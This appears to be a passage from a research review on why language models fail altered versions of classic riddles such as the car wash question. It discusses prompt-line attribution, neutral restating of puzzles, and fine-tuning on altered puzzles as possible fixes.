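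Developers may be able to fix failures on altered puzzles without attribution scores. In the rewording experiments, models did better on Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles in a new setting, so a developer could tell the model to restate each puzzle in neutral words before solving it. The model might restore the original puzzle while restating it. Beyer and Reed also found that unfamiliar words can make a standard puzzle much harder for a model, so this fix would need testing on original puzzles too.

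Attribution seems more promising for long instructions than for short puzzles. InterviewMate's prompt has more than 60 lines, and nobody knows which of them stopped STAR from working. Removing one line at a time, with 20 replies for each version, would take about 1,200 replies. If removing "Lead with specifics" restored the correct answer, the developer would then test the prompt without that line on other questions with a hidden requirement, and on questions where walking is right. If no single line made a difference, the developer would have to remove lines in groups, in case several lines could each cause the failure on their own.

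### Training on altered puzzles

Training might be a more lasting solution than instructions, since the rest of the prompt can weaken an instruction's effect. Fascendini and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on examples in which the form of a question does not match what answering it requires, but they leave open whether this would reduce the error or help with anything other than riddles. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on altered puzzles and tested it on puzzles it had not seen.

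Such a study would have to distinguish several kinds of success. A model trained on a version of the cowboy riddle in which he leaves on Monday might handle one in which he leaves on Tuesday but still fail on the altered surgeon riddle. It might handle every new riddle but still answer the car wash question wrongly by recommending walking. Or it might learn that riddles have literal answers, which would improve its score on every altered riddle but sharply lower its score on the originals. Training on both versions of some riddles and testing on both versions of others would reveal this last outcome.

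The training could also replace one memorized answer with another. Li and colleagues warn that the viral car wash question may have entered training data and raised models' scores. A model that has learned "drive" from it would pass the original test but also advise someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. An attribution could help to detect this. If training had taught the model to use the purpose of the trip, replacing "wash my car" with "buy a gift card" should change the contrastive score much more than it did before training, including in scenarios outside the training data. If the model had only learned a new answer to the words "car wash", the score would hardly change.
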